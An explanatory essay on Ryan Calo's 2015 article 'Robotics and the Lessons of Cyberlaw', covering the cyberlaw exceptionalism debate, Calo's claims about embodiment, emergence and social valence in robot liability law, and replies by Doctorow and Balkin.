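# Ryan Calo's "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" and the debate over how robots challenge law

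## Cyberlaw and the question of whether a technology needs its own law

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, published in the California Law Review in June 2015, Ryan Calo argued that robots will force systematic changes in American law, as the Internet did before them, and that lawyers should study robots as a field in its own right. Calo, then an assistant professor of law at the University of Washington, based his argument on three features of robots: they act physically on the world, they do useful things that nobody predicted, and people treat them as social beings even when they know they aren't. Cyberlaw, a field in which Calo had worked, is the legal scholarship and policy debate about the Internet that began in the mid-1990s. When he announced a draft of the article in March 2014, in *Robotics and the New Cyberlaw*, he noted that the military and companies such as Google and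 Amazon, which had developed the Internet, were now investing in robotics. He wondered whether cyberlaw was still the right field for studying what they would make.

Lawyers had already had a version of this argument once, about the Internet itself.

### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught law at the University of Chicago, told a conference there on the law of cyberspace that its subject did not, in effect, exist. The title of his talk, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, came from Gerhard Casper, a former dean who had been proud that Chicago offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, racing, kicks and veterinary care. But Easterbrook argued that a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand torts (the law of civil wrongs, such as injuries) very well.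 The student would do better to take courses in torts, property and commercial law and then apply the general rules to horses.

Easterbrook also complained that lawyers know too little about computers to make law for them. He expected anything he knew about cyberspace to be out of date in five years. Courts had not even settled how much a researcher may photocopy, although the photocopier was an old machine that everyone understood. His answer to what lawmakers should do about computer networks was "By and large, nothing." He did recommend clarifying general property law and applying it to networks, for instance by making rights in domain names clearer, so that people could strike their own bargains.

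Lawyers can answer the complaint about ignorance by learning some computer science, but the complaint about general rules would stand even if every lawyer could program.

Lawrence Lessig, who was in the audience, replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). He accepted Easterbrook's standard, that a specialized course should illuminate the whole of law, and argued that cyberspace meets it. In his account, four things constrain what people do. Law threatens punishment, social norms work through a community's disapproval, and markets work through price. Architecture, the physical world as people find it, also constrains them, as when a wall prevents snooping. Online, the architecture is code, meaning the human-made software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is.

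Lessig used the example of selling pornography to children. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse the sale, but a website's operator cannot tell who sent a request, so the same law achieves much less online. A legislature that wants the old result has to get the code changed, perhaps by encouraging browsers that signal when the user is a minor. Regulation through code also worried Lessig, because people rarely notice that code reflects a choice. AOL, then a large online service, limited its chat rooms to 23 people. Users would probably assume the limit was unavoidable, though a programmer could as easily have set it at 230. A government that regulates through code can therefore escape blame. Lessig saw the same tactic offline in a rule that stopped doctors at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion, so that patients would mistake the government's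 position for their doctor's advice.

In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig wrote that his claim was specific to cyberspace and that he was not defending the law of the horse. Anyone who wanted a law of robots therefore could not simply borrow his answer, but would have to show what robots reveal about law.

### How exceptional is exceptional?

Legal exceptionalism is the view that a technology calls for systematic change in law or legal institutions. *Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996) presented its strongest form. Johnson and Post argued that people rely on borders to know which rules apply to them, but online messages travel without regard to borders. If Minnesota may regulate any gambling site that its residents can open, then Singapore and Iraq may regulate American sites on the same ground, and every site falls under every country's law at once. They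 proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place whose participants would make their own law. Territorial governments would mostly defer to that law, much as they let churches and clubs run their own affairs.

Easterbrook is at the opposite end of the debate. Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, also disputed the views of those he called "regulation skeptics", who thought states could not regulate cyberspace at all. Calo places Lessig somewhere in the middle, as a scholar who thinks the Internet exposes ambiguities already in the law.

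Calo also wanted a middle position, but a different one. Under his test, a technology is exceptional if its entry into the mainstream requires systematic change to the law or its institutions in order to preserve the existing balance of values or, where that is impossible, to replace it. Treating a technology as exceptional because legislatures have passed statutes about it would be too lenient, since dozens of states already had laws on robots, while requiring a separate sovereign would be too strict.

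Railroads are his first example. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, was a ground for liability before there were trains, but railroads arguably made it spread quickly through the law as the general standard for deciding who pays for an accident. His other main example is radio. President Calvin Coolidge signed an act that created the Federal Radio Commission, which later became the Federal Communications Commission. A technology can therefore pass the test by changing doctrine or institutions. Calo, who had already proposed a federal robotics commission, thought robots might do both.

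Under Calo's test, a technology is exceptional if it *requires* systematic change, but he says of his historical examples only that people *perceived* the changes as necessary. The difference matters for radio, because the fact that Congress built an institution around it proves only that Congress thought radio needed one. Easterbrook had cited the government's allocation of broadcast licenses as a plain failure, and Calo concedes in a footnote that a new agency is not always welcome. The test also has no threshold for how many doctrines must shift before the change counts as systematic, so two people could agree on every prediction about robots and still disagree about whether robots are exceptional.

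### Calo's method, tried on the Internet

Calo identifies the features that set a technology apart from earlier technologies and from its own components, which he calls its essential qualities, and then traces legal disputes back to them. He finds that the Internet's essential qualities are connection, collaboration and control. Connection means that anyone can reach anyone, cheaply and at any distance. Collaboration means that people meet in shared online spaces and rework what they find there, which leads to many of the copyright fights. Control means that whoever runs the network or the website can watch users and steer them, and Calo places privacy and net neutrality here.

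Connection, for example, raised the question of where a company can be sued. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a state's courts may hear a case against an outsider only if the outsider has purposefully taken advantage of doing business in that state. In *Zippo Mfg. Co. v. Zippo Dot Com, Inc.* (1997), the Pennsylvania maker of Zippo lighters sued a California news service over the domain name zippo.com. The news service had no office, employee or server in Pennsylvania, but it had about 3,000 paying subscribers there, roughly two percent of its total, and agreements with seven Pennsylvania access providers. The federal district court ruled that the case could proceed in Pennsylvania. It set out a sliding scale, from passive sites that only post information, which do not expose their owners to suit in a distant state, to companies that knowingly and repeatedly send files to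 customers under contract in a state, which can be sued there.

Calo summarizes the ruling as holding that an "interactive" website was enough. But the judge wrote, in a passage included in the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the case, that this was "not even an interactivity case", because the company had sold subscriptions to Pennsylvanians and not just exchanged information with them through a site. He also reasoned that doing business across a state line should not count differently because it happens online, which is close to what Easterbrook would have said. Calo himself calls the change that connection brought "largely quantitative". The example therefore supports his claim that the Internet's qualities generate the disputes more than it supports the idea that the disputes need new law.

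Calo was premature in 2015 when he counted jurisdiction among the questions that courts had largely answered. In April 2025 the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, decided *Briskin v. Shopify*, a suit over an e-commerce company's secret collection of a customer's personal data. According to *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, the court held that the interception was a relevant contact with California even though Shopify entered the state only electronically, and it overruled earlier decisions that had required a defendant to single out the state. A three-judge panel of the same court had reached the opposite result. Still, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases*, the full court asked familiar questions: whether Shopify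 had aimed its conduct at California, whether the claims arose from that conduct, and whether it was fair to make the company defend itself there.

### Who pays when software fails

American law mostly ties liability to fault. A negligent defendant pays only for foreseeable harm, meaning the kind of harm the defendant should have anticipated. Commercial sellers of defective products often face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge.

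Software makers and websites have escaped much of this liability, and Calo names two rules that helped them. The first is the economic loss doctrine, under which a plaintiff generally cannot recover in tort for a financial loss that involves no injury to a person or to other property. Courts applied it to lost data, as a federal appeals court did in a 1994 suit against IBM. Early computers ran software from many third parties and crashed often, and judges did not want to divide the blame among everyone who had contributed. Few people now would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript.

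The second rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, says that nobody may treat an online platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. If one Facebook user defrauds another on the site, Facebook is not liable for the fraud. Part of the reasoning concerned free speech, since a platform that could be sued over any post would have to police all of them.

Calo sees both rules as part of a bargain that let the digital economy grow. He thinks the bargain was possible because only information was at stake. The economic loss doctrine does not by its terms cover physical harm, and courts had already let people sue when faulty software injured them.

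### What counts as a robot

Calo's working definition of a robot is an artificial object or system that senses, processes and acts upon the world to at least some degree. A laptop that has a camera can sense and process, but it cannot act on its surroundings. A camera-equipped car that someone steers by remote control can sense and act, but the person steering does the processing. Each of the three abilities is a matter of degree. The Mars rover, for example, takes instructions from NASA but will not necessarily carry out one that would send it over a cliff.

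Acting is the hardest part to define. A screen changes the room it is in, and flashing lights can set off a seizure, so a loose definition would include every smartphone. Calo proposes that a system acts to the extent that it changes its environment directly, and that merely providing information in an intelligible form does not count. He tests this with a hypothetical projected image of a person that seems to walk around a room, talks with visitors through sensors and speakers, and can order takeout on a line of credit. Calo thinks it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts.

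This concession may be larger than Calo acknowledges. The projection has no motors and gets food to the door by sending a message and spending money. If that counts as acting, a lot of software with a payment account is close to being a robot, and the physical body that distinguishes robots from the Internet seems optional. Calo requires a body for robots "in the strongest, fullest sense" and calls the rest a continuum.

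### Modest machines, large effects

The article's claims do not depend on machines that think like people. Calo wrote that little in the literature gave him confidence that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and he cited philosophers who doubted it ever could. One of them, Jerry Fodor, had asked how a program could determine which of its beliefs to reconsider each time it acted.

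Calo also had a legal reason to leave conscious machines out, the "Copy or Vote Paradox." Suppose a machine announces that it is self-aware and nobody can refute it. The Supreme Court has called procreation a basic civil right, and the machine can reproduce only by copying itself. The copies then ask to count toward representation in Congress, and later to vote. A being that could both vote and copy itself without limit would overwhelm any democracy, so the law would have to deny it one of two fundamental rights. Calo complained that scholars who write about conscious machines tend to pick one question they can handle, such as whether anyone may switch the machine off, which he called "cheating."

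Calo summed up his position by reversing that of Herbert Simon, the economist and early AI researcher. In a 1965 book on automation, Simon called himself radical about the technology, because he believed computers would one day do almost everything people can, but conservative about its effects on society. Calo was conservative about the technology and expected robotics to advance mostly by solving known problems and cutting costs, but he thought even this much progress would unsettle the law. He acknowledged at the end that he might have underestimated the pace.

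### What carries over from cyberlaw

In 2014, Calo argued that robots deserve a separate field of study, and that this field should take its methods from cyberlaw. It should borrow Lessig's point about code, for example. Cyberlaw scholars asked how software constrains people, and with robots, scholars also need to ask how people can use law and code to constrain software.

Another lesson of cyberlaw is to take analogies seriously. Judges compare new things to familiar ones, and the comparison they choose can decide the case. Police may need stronger legal grounds to read an email if it is treated like a sealed letter than if it is treated like a postcard. Regulators and scholars were already drawing analogies for robots. The Food and Drug Administration approved surgical robots on a faster track because they resembled laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, and scholars were arguing over whether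 a robot is more like an animal, a child or a slave.

The last is the habit of working with engineers. Easterbrook had joked that nobody at the 1996 conference was about to win a Nobel Prize for computer science, and Calo says he "was clearly wrong" on this. Cyberlaw scholars learned the technology, some held posts in computer science departments, and We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy, drew nearly as many roboticists as lawyers. That answers Easterbrook's complaint about ignorance. His complaint about general rules is harder to answer. Calo replies that it makes sense to study a technology as one subject when it upsets the same assumption in several areas of law at once, such as crime, tort and copyright.

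## Calo's case: why embodiment, emergence and social valence strain the law

Calo identifies embodiment, emergence and social valence as the three essential qualities of robots. He argues that each removes something lawyers rely on when they decide who is responsible for a harm. Embodiment upsets rules that depend on who made the product, emergence means that nobody foresaw the harm, and social valence blurs the line between people and things. He does not think any of these qualities is new, since objects have always injured people and people have always grown fond of objects.

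### Embodiment

Embodiment means that software can injure people or damage property. Causing harm from a distance is not in itself a new legal question, since a 1925 Montana case had already established that a bullet can trespass on land where the shooter may not go. Unlike a bullet, a robot runs code, which may come from a corporate laboratory, a teenager's bedroom or both. That code interacts with other code, the operator's instructions and sensor data, and engineers cannot test every combination. A small difference in software can make two robots with identical bodies behave very differently.

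The rules that shielded software makers from liability, such as the economic loss doctrine, do not cover bodily injury. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) cited lawsuits over such injuries, including suits over computerized radiation machines that malfunctioned and a grandfather's suit over a fuel system that allegedly stalled his vehicle and led to his grandson's death. In those cases, one company had assembled the system for one known job. When Calo wrote, no court had decided who pays when a general-purpose robot hurts someone.

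Calo uses 3D printers, which build objects from a design file, to show how a victim could end up with nobody to sue. He draws on a 2013 essay about the printers by the law professor Nora Engstrom. Suppose a company sells a design for a toothbrush, and a customer prints it at home and cuts her gums on it. If she had bought the toothbrush in a store, she could have sued under strict liability. But strict liability applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products, so it does not cover a neighbor's lemonade stand. In this case, the company sold her only the design, and she made the toothbrush herself.

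She might go after the design company instead. A popcorn company would probably be strictly liable if its bag caught fire in a customer's microwave, even though the customer did the cooking. But product liability law generally covers only tangible things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court considered a mushroom encyclopedia that was wrong about which mushrooms were poisonous, and refused to treat it as a product. If a design file is like the encyclopedia, the customer must prove that somebody was careless, and Engstrom worries that many such victims would get too little or nothing. Calo says only that courts may or may not treat robot software the same way.

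The decided cases leave more room for liability than this example suggests. In *Open Robotics*, Calo cites an earlier judgment against the maker of faulty navigational charts after a plane crash that killed three people. That suit was entirely about bad information. The injured customer's lawyer would compare the design file to the chart, while the company's lawyer would compare it to the encyclopedia. The rule is unsettled, as Calo says, but a court could compensate the customer without creating new law.

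Embodiment also blurs the difference between informing people and acting on them. Some cars warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, and others push back through the steering wheel. Calo tells of a colleague who dropped and broke his phone because an exterminator's advertisement in a fitness app made a spider appear to run across it. According to a standard summary of American tort law, someone who yells "snake" on a hiking trail to frighten a walker commits assault and must pay for the resulting damage. Calo thinks courts may have to reconsider how they distinguish display from force.

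### The proposal to shield open robots

Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, and robot makers might hope for something similar. Calo thinks Congress would be "hard pressed" to provide it, because robots can cause physical harm and the free speech arguments behind Section 230 don't carry over. He notes that more speech may be the cure for bad speech, but a physical harm such as arson can't be cured with more of the same.

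Four years earlier, Calo had asked Congress for such a shield. He distinguished closed robots, which have a set function and run only the manufacturer's software, from open ones, which have no set function and can be reprogrammed or rebuilt by anyone. If the Roomba, a closed robot vacuum cleaner, ran over a pet's tail in normal use, its maker, iRobot, might be liable, but it could anticipate such accidents and add warnings. Some owners dressed a Roomba as a frog and sent it across a road to reenact the video game Frogger. If that had caused an accident, iRobot could have blamed the owners for altering the product.

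The manufacturer of an open robot cannot foresee what strangers will program the robot to do. It also cannot defend itself by claiming misuse or alteration, because it sold the robot for people to alter. Early buyers would include elderly and disabled people, who make sympathetic plaintiffs, and the manufacturer would probably have money. Calo feared that one or two well-publicized lawsuits would push nearly every serious company into building closed robots. He thought this would slow the industry, since open computers had owed much of their success to programs written by outsiders.

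Calo proposed a selective immunity for manufacturers of open robots. Nobody could sue them over an injury that resulted from the owner's chosen use, from outside software the owner ran, or from hardware the owner added or changed. If a robot running someone else's "yard work" program broke a neighbor's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbor could sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer would stay liable for accidents with an unmodified robot running its own software, and for damage caused entirely by negligent design of the platform. Software developers would get no immunity, because they usually know what their program is for.

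Calo's proposal is weakest on proof. He says it is extremely difficult to discover whether hardware or software caused an accident, and harder still to identify which program. Yet he proposes a presumption against suit unless the plaintiff can show that the problem clearly came from the platform's design. That shifts the difficulty from the manufacturer to the person the robot injured. Calo saw part of the problem, and warned that the sight of uncompensated victims could hurt the industry as much as lawsuits would. He suggested that owners carry insurance priced by the robot's strength, mobility and intended use, but an owner could still insure a harmless robot and then add a dangerous attachment. He also suggested that the immunity might expire once the industry had matured.

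In a 2014 opinion piece on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Calo was still calling for "a kind of Section 230 immunity for robotics". His doubts about Congress in the 2015 article are therefore about politics, and the precedents he cites weaken them. Congress had limited lawsuits against the makers of two products that can kill, small planes in 1994 and guns in 2005.

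### Emergence

Roboticists more often call useful, unpredicted behavior "autonomy", but Calo avoids that word because it suggests that the robot decided to act, and he saw nothing like intent in the robots of his day. He instead uses "emergence", a term he takes from the writer Steven Johnson. A common example is an ant colony, where ants following simple rules together accomplish tasks that look intelligent. Engineers want emergent behavior from machines because it saves them from programming every movement, and because a machine may find a solution that no person would have found. Gillette reportedly fed some parameters into a program called the Creativity Machine and got a patentable improvement to the toothbrush.

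The choice of the word "emergence" matters legally because it implies that no one, including the robot, intended the harm. If the robot had intentions, lawyers could at least argue about whether to treat it as the culprit.

Calo's first two examples are programs that already existed. The artist Darius Kazemi built a bot that buys random items on Amazon, and Calo imagines it buying Nazi memorabilia in France, where selling such things can break the law. Kazemi's criminal liability would depend on whether he intended this, knew of it or at least had reason to know. The television host Stephen Colbert had a Twitter account that automatically put the names of Fox News personalities into movie reviews. One tweet implied that a news anchor had taken communion while drunk. Most readers would recognize the joke, but a similar system could easily produce a sentence that would be defamatory if a person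 wrote it. A court would then have to either hold someone responsible for words they never specifically intended or leave the victim without a remedy.

Neither bot is a very good example of emergence as Calo defines it, because one picks at random, the other swaps names, and neither solves a problem in a surprising way. A person who lets a program buy anything can also expect it to buy something illegal eventually. Calo himself had pointed out in *Open Robotics* that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm came about.

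In his other, harder case, a person tells a household robot to clean or to deliver a package, and the robot does so in an unexpected way that severely injures someone. The owner gave an ordinary instruction, and the manufacturer sold a machine whose appeal was that it worked things out for itself. The law professor Jack Balkin also took up the problem of dividing responsibility in such cases first in his reply, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015).

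Emergence causes problems even before a court asks what the defendant knew. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a plaintiff can sometimes win without showing what the defendant did wrong. In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby. The owner has to explain such an accident because barrels do not normally fall out of well-run warehouses, and the owner knows more than the victim about what happened. Courts still apply the doctrine in medical cases. In 1944, California's highest court applied it to the case of a patient who was injured while unconscious in surgery.

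But the plaintiff must first show that the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Calo asks what happens when several robotic systems help diagnose and treat a patient, who wakes up hurt. The hospital, the manufacturers and several programmers each control some of what the systems do, and perhaps nobody controls all of it. If judges insist on exclusive control, the patient loses the benefit of the doctrine in just the situation where it was useful. The requirement comes from decided cases, but Calo is predicting that robots will keep plaintiffs from meeting it.

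Control matters in international law too. Ships have rights of passage partly because a state is responsible for the people in command. Calo reports that Craig Allen, a scholar of maritime law, considered whether self-steering submarines qualify for these rights. Calo notes that China has a strategic reason to say that American ones do not.

### Victims without perpetrators

In each of these cases, Calo sees a victim who suffers a real harm that was no natural accident, but the law can find no perpetrator. He expects criminal law to respond first by relaxing mens rea. American law mostly reserves strict criminal liability for minor matters such as traffic violations and a few sensitive ones such as sex with a minor. Calo suggests a new misdemeanor for deploying a machine physically capable of a specific harm, if that harm then happens. He speaks of "emergent theft or homicide" and compares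 the offense to existing ones such as obstruction. The new misdemeanor would publicly acknowledge the victim's injury and discourage people from using dangerous machines without a good reason.

This would be a large step, because the owner of the package-delivering robot could get a criminal record for an accident that, by assumption, nobody could have predicted. Calo calls the idea plausible but does not say how a court would distinguish a machine capable of a specific harm from one that is simply heavy.

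Calo expects foreseeability to matter less in accident law. He points out that holding owners or manufacturers strictly liable doesn't work by itself, because courts still require the harm to be foreseeable. If a useful machine surprises everyone involved, the plaintiff loses with or without strict liability. So he looks to financial and environmental regulation, where lawmakers set default rules and liability rules that keep the overall risk tolerable. That approach suits harms that arise from interactions between systems. Calo mentions a book listed on Amazon for millions of dollars and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, both of which came from programs reacting to one another. He does not draft a rule, though, or say who would decide what level of risk is tolerable.

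### Social valence

It takes very little to trigger social valence, people's tendency to treat robots as social beings. In a well-known 1944 experiment, people attributed social roles to simple shapes moving on a screen. Designers also encourage the response. Calo reports that Carnegie Mellon University made its nursing robot Pearl look more human so that patients would follow its advice to exercise and take their pills.

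Calo's main psychological evidence is a series of experiments by Peter Kahn and colleagues at the University of Washington. In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), they hypothesized that people may come to place robots in a category of their own, neither alive nor a mere object. Calo also calls this a hypothesis.

In one of the group's experiments, reported in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. An experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet. Robovie said that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway. The researchers then interviewed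 each child for about 50 minutes.

When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 percent of the children said yes, 48 percent said no, and 38 percent would not choose. Most thought it had feelings (60 percent) and could be their friend (77 percent). Fifty-four percent said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 percent for a person and none for a broom. But only 14 percent thought nobody could own Robovie, and 11 percent thought nobody could sell it. So many children believed that people may buy a robot but not treat it however they like, which is close to the legal status Calo has in mind.

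The study has limits as evidence about real robots. A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout, because no robot of the time could have kept up the conversation, and 81 percent of the children rejected the suggestion that a person was controlling it. The children therefore heard far better pleas than a real robot could have produced. Seventy percent of the 12-year-olds objected to putting Robovie in the closet, but only 37 percent of the 15-year-olds did. Severson and Carlson (2010) had already asked whether children who credit robots with minds are only pretending. Difficulty classifying robots also does not by itself prove that they belong to a new category, since children have to learn how to classify plants and germs too.

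For evidence about adults, Calo relies on a 2009 Stanford study by Victoria Groom and colleagues, who had people carry out tasks through robots of different designs. According to Calo, the more human the robot looked, the more its operators shared blame for failure and praise for success with it. He guesses that if a humanoid police robot killed someone, its model might disappear from the streets for a while, whereas after an officer shoots someone, other officers still carry guns the next day.

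The most striking evidence comes from soldiers. Calo quotes the writer Peter Singer's account of a bomb disposal soldier in Iraq who ran fifty meters under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. He also cites Julie Carpenter's research on military personnel who work with such robots. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, she found that their bonds with the robots were somewhat like those between people and beloved pets. Calo calls the battlefield stories anecdotal. He also notes that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the social effect is overrated and that machines with human features often just confuse people.

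### What attachment does to legal rules

If the effect is real, it matters in court because many rules depend on whether something is a person or a thing. Under the rescue doctrine, someone hurt while saving a person from danger can often recover damages from whoever created the danger. New York courts allowed this in 1921 for a man who went to help a fallen train passenger, but refused it in 1987 to a plaintiff who had rescued a cat from a roof. On this reasoning, a civilian hurt while pulling a robot out of traffic would get nothing. Calo asks whether that is still right if people's attachments to robots are deep and predictable. The law treats a man who runs into a burning house for his favorite hat as an oddity, but if most people would go back for a robot, a careless defendant could have foreseen the rescue.

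Damages raise a similar problem. A court normally awards the market price of a destroyed object, but a new robot of the same model would not replace one its owner loved, and it might not work the same way. Calo imagines a robot that has come to trim a hedge in a certain wonderful way without training from its owner, and asks what a vandal who destroys it should pay.

Humanlike robots could also complicate how the law treats intent. If a driver tries to run over one person and kills another, the law transfers the intent to the actual victim, but if the driver was aiming at a fire hydrant, it treats the death as a tragic mistake. Calo thinks there is an argument for transferring intent when someone attacks a humanlike robot and injures a bystander. Privacy scholars mostly ask what information a device collects, but Calo suggests that a robot in the home could intrude on privacy by making people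 feel watched, even if it recorded nothing.

Kate Darling, a researcher on robot ethics, goes further and would consider legal protection for the robots. As Calo presents her argument, it rests on harm to people and doesn't require that robots can suffer. People who abuse a machine that they half see as human may damage their own character, and onlookers may find the abuse painful to watch. The comparison is with cruelty to animals, which so often accompanies violence toward people that some jurisdictions send child welfare officers to homes where someone has mistreated an animal. No one had established such a link for robots, and Calo says only that there could be pressure to look for one.

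Calo concludes that the law may be about to create a new category of legal subject, halfway between person and object, and that it "will have to make room" for this category. He calls it a "quasi res", roughly an "almost-thing". The law could instead go rule by rule, treating a robot as person-like for damages and transferred intent but as a tool everywhere else. Calo thinks courts and scholars would be tempted to connect the rules anyway. The new category is the most speculative of his predictions, and the cases he cites don't require it. The law already treats pets as property and punishes cruelty to them without using a third category.

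### When the qualities combine

The three qualities reinforce one another. People respond socially to a robot partly because it has a body and seems to act spontaneously. Unpredictable software also becomes a more urgent legal problem once it can physically hurt someone, because courts are less willing to let an innocent person bear a physical injury than a financial loss.

Suppose an elderly man owns an open household robot that runs programs from several companies. The robot learns its own way of carrying laundry downstairs. One day it begins to topple, and he breaks his hip trying to catch it. The manufacturer blames the other companies' software, and nobody had foreseen that the robot would use the stairs this way. A judge might add that the man was hurt trying to save a possession. Each argument is defensible on its own, but together they leave him to pay for his own treatment.

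In an example like this, the existing rules come from cases about barrels, cats, charts and mushrooms. Calo predicts that judges and legislators will find the results intolerable when they apply the same rules to robots. According to Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots*, he later analyzed hundreds of American cases from roughly 60 years and found that courts had used competing definitions of a robot and treated robots inconsistently, in ways that blurred the line between people and machines. That fits what he had written about social valence. But he also found that judges tended to picture robots as "discretionless machines", incapable of spontaneity, which suggests that courts had barely encountered emergence.

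## The case against Calo, and what AI has shown since

Calo's argument requires robots to differ from ordinary computers in some way that matters to the law. After reading a draft of the article, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow wrote in The Guardian in April 2014 that he could not think of a legal principle that would apply to a robot and be useless for a computer, or the reverse.

Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* had raised much the same objection a month earlier. On this view, a robot is only "a computer in a special case" or a specialized accessory for a computer, so a law about what robots may do is a law about which programs computers may run. The post also argued that cyberlaw was mostly bad law, the product of self-interested lobbyists and grandstanding, so its poor handling of robots was no surprise. If that is right, the problems Calo found are reasons to repair cyberlaw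 rather than create another field.

In *A Horse of a Different Color*, Calo quoted Doctorow and two other skeptics, the law professor Neil Richards and the robotics professor Bill Smart. They regard robots as tools that use complex software but are "no different in essence than a hammer".

### Calo's reply to Doctorow

Calo answered Doctorow by name in a 2014 paper for a Washington think tank, Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. The difference, he wrote, lies largely in embodiment, because the rules that protected the software industry stop at physical harm. He pointed to the economic loss doctrine and also to insurance, where courts had limited what insurers owe for software glitches on the ground that information is not a tangible good. Section 230 shields Facebook even for outsiders' apps that run on its site. Calo doubted that a robot app store would get the same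 protection if a drone app it sold injured someone. (He disclosed that he had advised one such store.)

This shows that physical harm changes the outcome, but it doesn't quite answer Doctorow's question. The same economic loss doctrine applies to laptops and robots, and it already gave no protection for the computer inside a malfunctioning radiation machine long before anyone proposed a law of robots. Doctorow could accept all of Calo's examples and still say that one set of rules covers both the few computers that hurt people and the many that don't.

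A claim about scale survives these objections. If a large share of software begins to move heavy objects, rules that used to excuse nearly every software maker will excuse far fewer, and lawmakers may have to strike a new bargain. As a fallback, Calo wrote that even if robots are just computers, computers that act on the world without human intervention have become too complex for most officials to understand.

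### Balkin against "essential qualities"

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, admired Calo's article and expected a lot of later research to start from it, but he disagreed with its method in *The Path of Robotics Law*. His title echoes an 1897 lecture by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who urged lawyers to judge law by its social function and practical use instead of looking for the essence of legal concepts. Balkin wanted them to treat technology the same way, by asking which features of social life it makes salient, meaning which previously overlooked problems it brings to the foreground.

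Balkin's main evidence is that earlier lists of a technology's essential features became outdated. Thirty years before he wrote, people might have said that the essence of a cell phone was making calls away from home. In 1991, when people used the Internet mostly for email and swapping files, its essence might have seemed to be anonymity and the power to cross borders at will. By 1999 it was clearer that states could control traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought. A few years later, the Internet stood out for how easily it let strangers organize. Balkin therefore sees Calo's list for the Internet (connection, collaboration and control) as hindsight, drawn from two decades of people finding new uses for the technology.

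Balkin then applies this to embodiment. Computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. Calo uses the term to mean that programming can now cause physical harm. But lawyers find that striking only because judges had already limited liability for economic losses and Congress had given online services immunity for much of what their users do. If the law had made software companies pay for lost data from the start, a robot that can break a leg would seem much less like a legal turning point. Balkin also worries that the label "embodiment" would lead lawyers to neglect other harms. Several of Calo's examples of emergence, such as high-speed trading, pose no physical danger, but a stock market collapse can be catastrophic.

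Calo and Balkin disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Calo had defined essential qualities as distinguishing features, and he wrote that the possibilities and experiences a technology generates matter more to the law than its precise architecture. He also allowed that he might have "misdiagnosed" the qualities of robots. In practice, the two differ on how long a list of essential qualities should last. Balkin expected the puzzles of 2015 to give way to others as people found new uses for the machines. But a legislator who wants to prepare for a technology learns less from Balkin's view that its important features will emerge through use than from a list like Calo's.

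### Code by many hands

Like Calo, Balkin preferred "emergence" to "autonomy", at least for machines of that time, but he thought Calo had missed some causes of emergence. Calo traced unpredictable behavior mainly to complex algorithms, including ones that learn. Balkin added that many people build these systems in layers. One company makes the hardware, others write the operating system and the programs that run on it, outsiders add apps, and customers find uses that nobody planned. A self-driving car might download updates without its owner's knowledge and exchange information with other cars. Each layer can introduce a bug or an opening for hackers, and an accident may result from a combination that no contributor saw.

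Calo discussed this mixing of code under embodiment because he thought it became a serious problem once software could injure people. Balkin treats it as part of emergence. A court has the same difficulty finding someone to hold responsible for behavior nobody expected, whether it came from a learning algorithm or from six companies' software interacting.

He doesn't say who that should be. Someone who programs a robot to attack a person is an easy case, but in most others, intent and knowledge would be hard to prove. Negligence is difficult for a different reason. Everyone can foresee that a new machine will eventually hurt somebody, but each contributor may have been unable to foresee how or when. Strict liability would solve this, but Balkin warned that it might stifle a young industry and might not suit criminal law, where Calo had suggested a new offense.

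Balkin predicted that a company whose program writes a successful novel would play down the program's unpredictability and claim the copyright. If the same program defamed somebody, he expected the company to insist that no one could have foreseen it. He thought the law should anticipate this opportunism and divide the benefits and the responsibility rationally.

### The substitution effect

Balkin departs most from Calo on social valence. He argued that people let robots and AI systems stand in for people or animals in certain ways and for certain purposes, and reserve the right to stop when it suits them, but seldom mistake them for living things. He called this the substitution effect. A substitute teacher, for example, can explain fractions but doesn't receive the regular teacher's pension or all of the students' respect. Similarly, people may treat a robot as a "special-purpose" human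 being, regarding it as a comrade on the battlefield but as equipment when they draw up a budget.

This covers both the attachments Calo described and deliberate substitution. A government might send robots to war because they have no families and their destruction reduces public support little. An employer might prefer them because they don't join unions. Judges could also substitute, through legal fictions. They might pretend that an algorithm had a guilty mind so they could apply the usual rules on employers and accomplices to the people behind it, or treat a picture made by AI as an employee's work so copyright law could stay mostly as it is.

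None of this requires a body. Balkin pointed out that robots may seem alive because they move, but AI systems may seem alive because they speak, and people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement. He also thought that substitution hides the people involved. Someone whose companion robot sends private data to a corporation feels betrayed by the robot, even though the corporation collects the data.

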